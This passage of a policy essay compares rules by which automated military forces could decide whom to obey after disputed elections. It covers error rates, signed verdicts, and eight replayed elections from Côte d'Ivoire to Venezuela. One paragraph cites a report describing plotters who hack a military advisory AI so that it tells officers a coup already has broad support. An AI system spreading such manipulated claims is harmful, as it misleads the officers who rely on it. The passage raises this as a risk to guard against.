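Under the shield rule, an external certifier's verdict can stop the machines from attacking someone but cannot make them do anything. Vasili Arkhipov, second-in-command of the Soviet submarine B-59, had a similar power during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the submarine's commanders considered firing nuclear torpedoes. Under Soviet procedures, Arkhipov's refusal to consent prevented the launch, but he had no power to order one.

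Grimal and Pollard ask in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* whether a robot should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful. An order to arrest the winner of an election is not manifestly unlawful while two people claim to have won. With an outside verdict, a machine would only have to check whether the order targets the person the certifier named, without judging the election itself.

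A wrong verdict does limited harm here because human police can still arrest the loser, even though the machines cannot, and the rightful president remains in command. The loser might use his immunity to lead an uprising, so the protection should end after a fixed period or cover only detention and lethal force. A forged verdict could give someone the same immunity but not control of the force.

Contradictory verdicts are easier to handle if the machines use them to decide whom to protect than if they use them to pick a commander. If one organisation names the incumbent and another names the challenger, the machines can protect both people, even though they couldn't take orders from both.

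A late verdict is a more serious problem, because armed men may move quickly, as they did against the Ivorian and Gambian commissions. The shield should therefore cover every candidate, the commission, its staff and the ballots from before polling day until the dispute is over. This protection would work even if no outside body issued a verdict.

The shield's main weakness is that it leaves the wrong person in command when the country's own institutions have named him the winner. If Gbagbo had commanded automated forces, the shield would have kept them from attacking Ouattara, but they could still have fired on Ouattara's supporters in Abidjan unless it also covered unarmed demonstrators. ECOWAS's 2001 protocol already forbids the use of weapons to disperse non-violent demonstrations, so a West African government would have little basis for objecting to that addition.

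### A verdict that breaks a tie or counts as one vote

The tie-break rule and the voting rule give the same answer whenever all three bodies name a candidate. If the commission and the court agree, they have two of the three votes. If they disagree, the certifier's vote decides under either rule.

The two rules differ when a body has not named a winner. If only the commission has named one, the machines follow the commission under the tie-break rule, because there is no disagreement to settle. Under the voting rule, they go on hold until they get a second vote. This makes the voting rule safer against a president who has captured one institution and silenced the other, but it also lets an incumbent block a transfer of power by keeping the court from sitting, if the certifier is silent too.

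Under these rules, a wrong or forged outside verdict matters only if at least one domestic body supports the same candidate. If the verdict is late, the machines may have to wait for it when the commission and the court disagree, but otherwise they can act without it. A second outside organisation that contradicts the certifier has no influence unless it has its own vote.

Letting several outside bodies vote on the winner could help, provided they check the count separately. In December 2010 they did not, so votes for Ouattara from the UN, ECOWAS and the African Union would have provided no more evidence than a single vote.

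The force needs a separate rule for annulments. Malawi's judges cancelled the 2019 result without naming a winner. If the force treated this as a disagreement between the court and the commission, it would turn to the outside verdict, and observers had praised the election. An annulment should instead cancel the commission's declaration, and whoever national law leaves in office should stay in command until the new election.

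Both rules fail when the president controls the commission and the court, because he then has two votes and the certifier can't change the result, however good its evidence. Venezuela's president controlled both in 2024.

### A verdict for human commanders

The advisory rule comes closest to present practice. Officers can reject a wrong verdict and telephone the certifier to check a suspicious one. They can wait in barracks if the verdict is late or missing, and weigh the evidence if two organisations contradict each other. All of this depends on officers being willing to act on the truth, and the verdicts in Côte d'Ivoire did not secure that willingness.

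The effect of an outside verdict also depends on how many people are in the chain of command. If hundreds of officers each control a small group of machines, as Forethought suggests, the president needs many of them to cooperate, and the officers still face a coordination problem. If one general controls everything, the verdict reaches only one person, who may owe his job to the president.

Officers may also receive the verdict through an AI system. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that opaque AI in command settings can suppress dissent and make institutions rely on it too much, and recommends a ban on AI systems that issue battlefield commands to soldiers. Forethought's coup report describes how plotters could hack a widely used advisory system and have it tell every officer at once that the coup already has broad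 support. Officers who tend to join the likely winner would be especially vulnerable. The certifier should therefore send its statement directly to officers and release it to the public at the same time, so that officers can compare what the system tells them with what everyone else has heard.

### How often would each rule name the wrong person?

Suppose that in a disputed two-candidate election the commission and the court each have a 0.3 chance of naming the loser, and the certifier has a 0.1 chance. These invented rates are probably far too high for ordinary elections, but the rules are meant for elections in which something has gone wrong.

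Assume at first that the errors are independent, so that a mistake by one body makes a mistake by another no more likely. The voting rule then names the loser if at least two of the three bodies are wrong:

- All three are wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009.
- The commission and the court are wrong and the certifier is right: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081.
- The certifier and exactly one domestic body are wrong: 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.042.

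Together these come to 13.2 per cent. A stricter rule could require all three bodies to agree. The machines would then accept the loser as the winner only if all three bodies were wrong, which would happen 0.9 per cent of the time. They would accept the true winner only if all three were right, which would happen 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 44.1 per cent of the time. In the remaining 55 per cent of cases they would go on hold.

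If one president has captured both the commission and the court, they may always give the same answer and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The voting rule would then always give their answer, so it would also be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Wrong, independent errors | Hold, independent errors | Wrong, joint capture | Hold, joint capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier alone (transfer) | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
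| Two of three (voting or tie-break) | 13.2% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| All three must agree | 0.9% | 55% | 3% | 34% |

Adding two unreliable voters to a fairly reliable one made the result worse, even when their errors were independent. If the outside certifier has error rate *e*, the voting rule errs with probability 0.09 + 0.42*e*, which is higher than *e* when *e* is below about 0.155. A country that believes its certifier's error rate is below that threshold would do better to follow the certifier alone.

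The case for voting is that the certifier may not deserve this trust. Suppose a foreign government has captured it and always makes it name the loser. The transfer rule is then wrong every time. The voting rule is wrong only when the commission or the court also errs, which happens 51 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. This is still a terrible rate, but the foreign government's candidate would need a ruling from at least one institution inside the country.

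Adding outside voters helps if they judge independently. Suppose three organisations have one vote each and independent error rates of 0.1, and the rule requires three votes out of five. Even if the commission and the court are captured together, this rule errs only 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent under the three-body rule. But if the organisations copy one another, as in December 2010, their three votes always decide the result, and the rule errs as often as the body they copied, 10 per cent of the time. It is then equivalent to the transfer rule.

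### Proving that a verdict is genuine

All of these calculations assume that the machines receive the verdict the certifier issued. The usual way to check this is with a digital signature. The certifier keeps a secret number, the private key, and the country loads a matching public key into every machine before the election. The certifier's software uses the private key to compute a signature from the exact text of the verdict, and a machine can check that signature with the public key. The check fails if someone changes even one letter of the verdict, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

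The text of the verdict should name the country and the election. Otherwise, somebody could resend an old verdict years later and its signature would still be valid. The text should also include a serial number, so that the machines can identify the latest statement if the certifier corrects itself.

A thief who steals the private key can sign anything. The certifier can reduce this risk by dividing signing power, so that a verdict needs signatures from, say, any three of five officials in different countries. If a spy had an independent one-in-ten chance of stealing each official's key, he could forge a verdict 10 per cent of the time if one official held the only key, but about 0.9 per cent of the time if he needed three of the five. As with the voters, the benefit disappears if one government can reach all five at once. Requiring more of the five to sign also makes a verdict easier to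 block. Under the three-of-five rule, three officials who refuse or cannot be found can stop it.

An attacker who cannot forge a message may still be able to jam it. Blycha and colleagues describe controls in physical devices that make a machine's authority lapse at pre-set limits if it loses its connection. Under an allegiance rule, a machine that had received no message by the end of the president's term would go on hold. Jamming could then keep the force from acting at home, but could not give the attacker command of it. An enemy might try this just before an invasion, so the hold must still allow the force to defend the border.

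Signatures cannot show that a verdict is honest. If a foreign government threatens the certifier's officials until they sign, the signature is still valid. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about the protocols AI agents use to identify themselves, which can show that someone authorised an agent but not whether that authority was validly granted.

Published vote records could provide a partial check. The certifier could attach the tally sheets to its verdict, and the machines could reject the verdict if the sheets did not add up to a win for the person it named. The Associated Press did a similar calculation for Venezuela. This check would stop a certifier that invented a result, but not one that discarded selected sheets. The OAS experts discarded sheets in Haiti, with some justification.

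The people who maintain the machines can get around all of this by replacing the public key, which in effect appoints a new certifier. The law should treat a change of key like a change to the allegiance rule and require approval from several institutions, including one the president does not control.

### Eight elections replayed

The table below applies the five designs to eight disputed elections. It uses the verdicts outsiders gave, and counts the Caribbean team's approval of Guyana's recount and the observers' early praise in Malawi as verdicts, although neither named a winner. Under the shield rule, the machines follow the highest court or, if the court named no winner, the commission. The advisory column shows what human commanders did. The table omits Kenya's 2017 election because it followed much the same course as Malawi's.

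| Election | Transfer | Shield | Tie-break | Voting | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010 | Ouattara | Gbagbo, but no attack on Ouattara | Ouattara | Ouattara, 2–1 | Gbagbo for four months |
| The Gambia, 2016 | Barrow | Barrow | Barrow | Barrow, 2–0 | Barrow, with foreign troops arriving |
| Guyana, 2020 | Ali, before the commission declares him | Ali, once declared | Ali, once declared | Ali, once declared | Ali, once declared |
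| Venezuela, 2024 | Hold | Maduro | Maduro | Maduro, 2–0 | Maduro |
| Bolivia, 2019 | Hold after Morales's term | Morales | Morales | Hold after Morales's term | Army chief asks Morales to resign |
| Malawi, 2019 | Mutharika, despite the annulment | Mutharika until the new election | Mutharika, despite the annulment | Mutharika, despite the annulment | Army protects the judges |
| Congo, 2018 | Hold | Tshisekedi | Tshisekedi | Tshisekedi, 2–0 | Tshisekedi |
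| Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Soldiers take power |

The evidence shows fairly clearly who won five of these elections: Ouattara in Côte d'Ivoire, Barrow in The Gambia, Ali in Guyana, González in Venezuela and Fayulu in Congo. The transfer rule puts the winner in command in three of them and holds in the other two. The tie-break and voting rules are also right in three, but they put the wrong person in command in Venezuela and Congo. The shield and advisory rules are right only in The Gambia and Guyana, although the shield would have protected Ouattara.

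The transfer rule does best partly because no outsider in the table named a loser as the winner. Haiti would have been a harder test, because the outside experts there may have put the wrong man in second place, but it had no army in 2011 and the dispute was over a place in the run-off. The transfer rule also leaves the machines on hold in four of the eight cases, and in Malawi it puts an early statement by observers ahead of a careful ruling by the country's own judges.

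If the OAS had named González the winner of Venezuela's 2024 election, the transfer rule would have given him control of the force and the shield rule would have protected him. Under the tie-break and voting rules, Maduro would still have kept control because the electoral commission and the court backed him.

A rule that required the commission, the court and the outside body to agree would have identified no winner in any of the eight elections, because the three never all named the same person. These cases are unusually difficult, so the rule would identify a winner more often in general, but it would fail to identify one in the disputes for which a country would want it.

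The human commanders in Malawi did better than machines following any of the four automatic rules would have, because they could tell that the court's ruling deserved more weight than the observers' praise. In Bolivia, however, the head of the armed forces pushed out President Morales just after he had agreed to a new election. Machines following any of the four rules would have kept obeying Morales until his term ended, and the country might have held the new vote with him still in office.

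The replay makes the rules look better than they should in one respect, because it assumes that presidents would have behaved the same way under them. A president who knew that two votes out of three decided who commanded his army would concentrate on those votes. If Gbagbo's security forces had kept the Ivorian commission's president from announcing the result, the vote would have been tied at one each, and under the voting rule the machines would have gone on hold. The tie-break rule would have been worse, because without a result from the commission the machines would have followed the Constitutional Council and obeyed Gbagbo.
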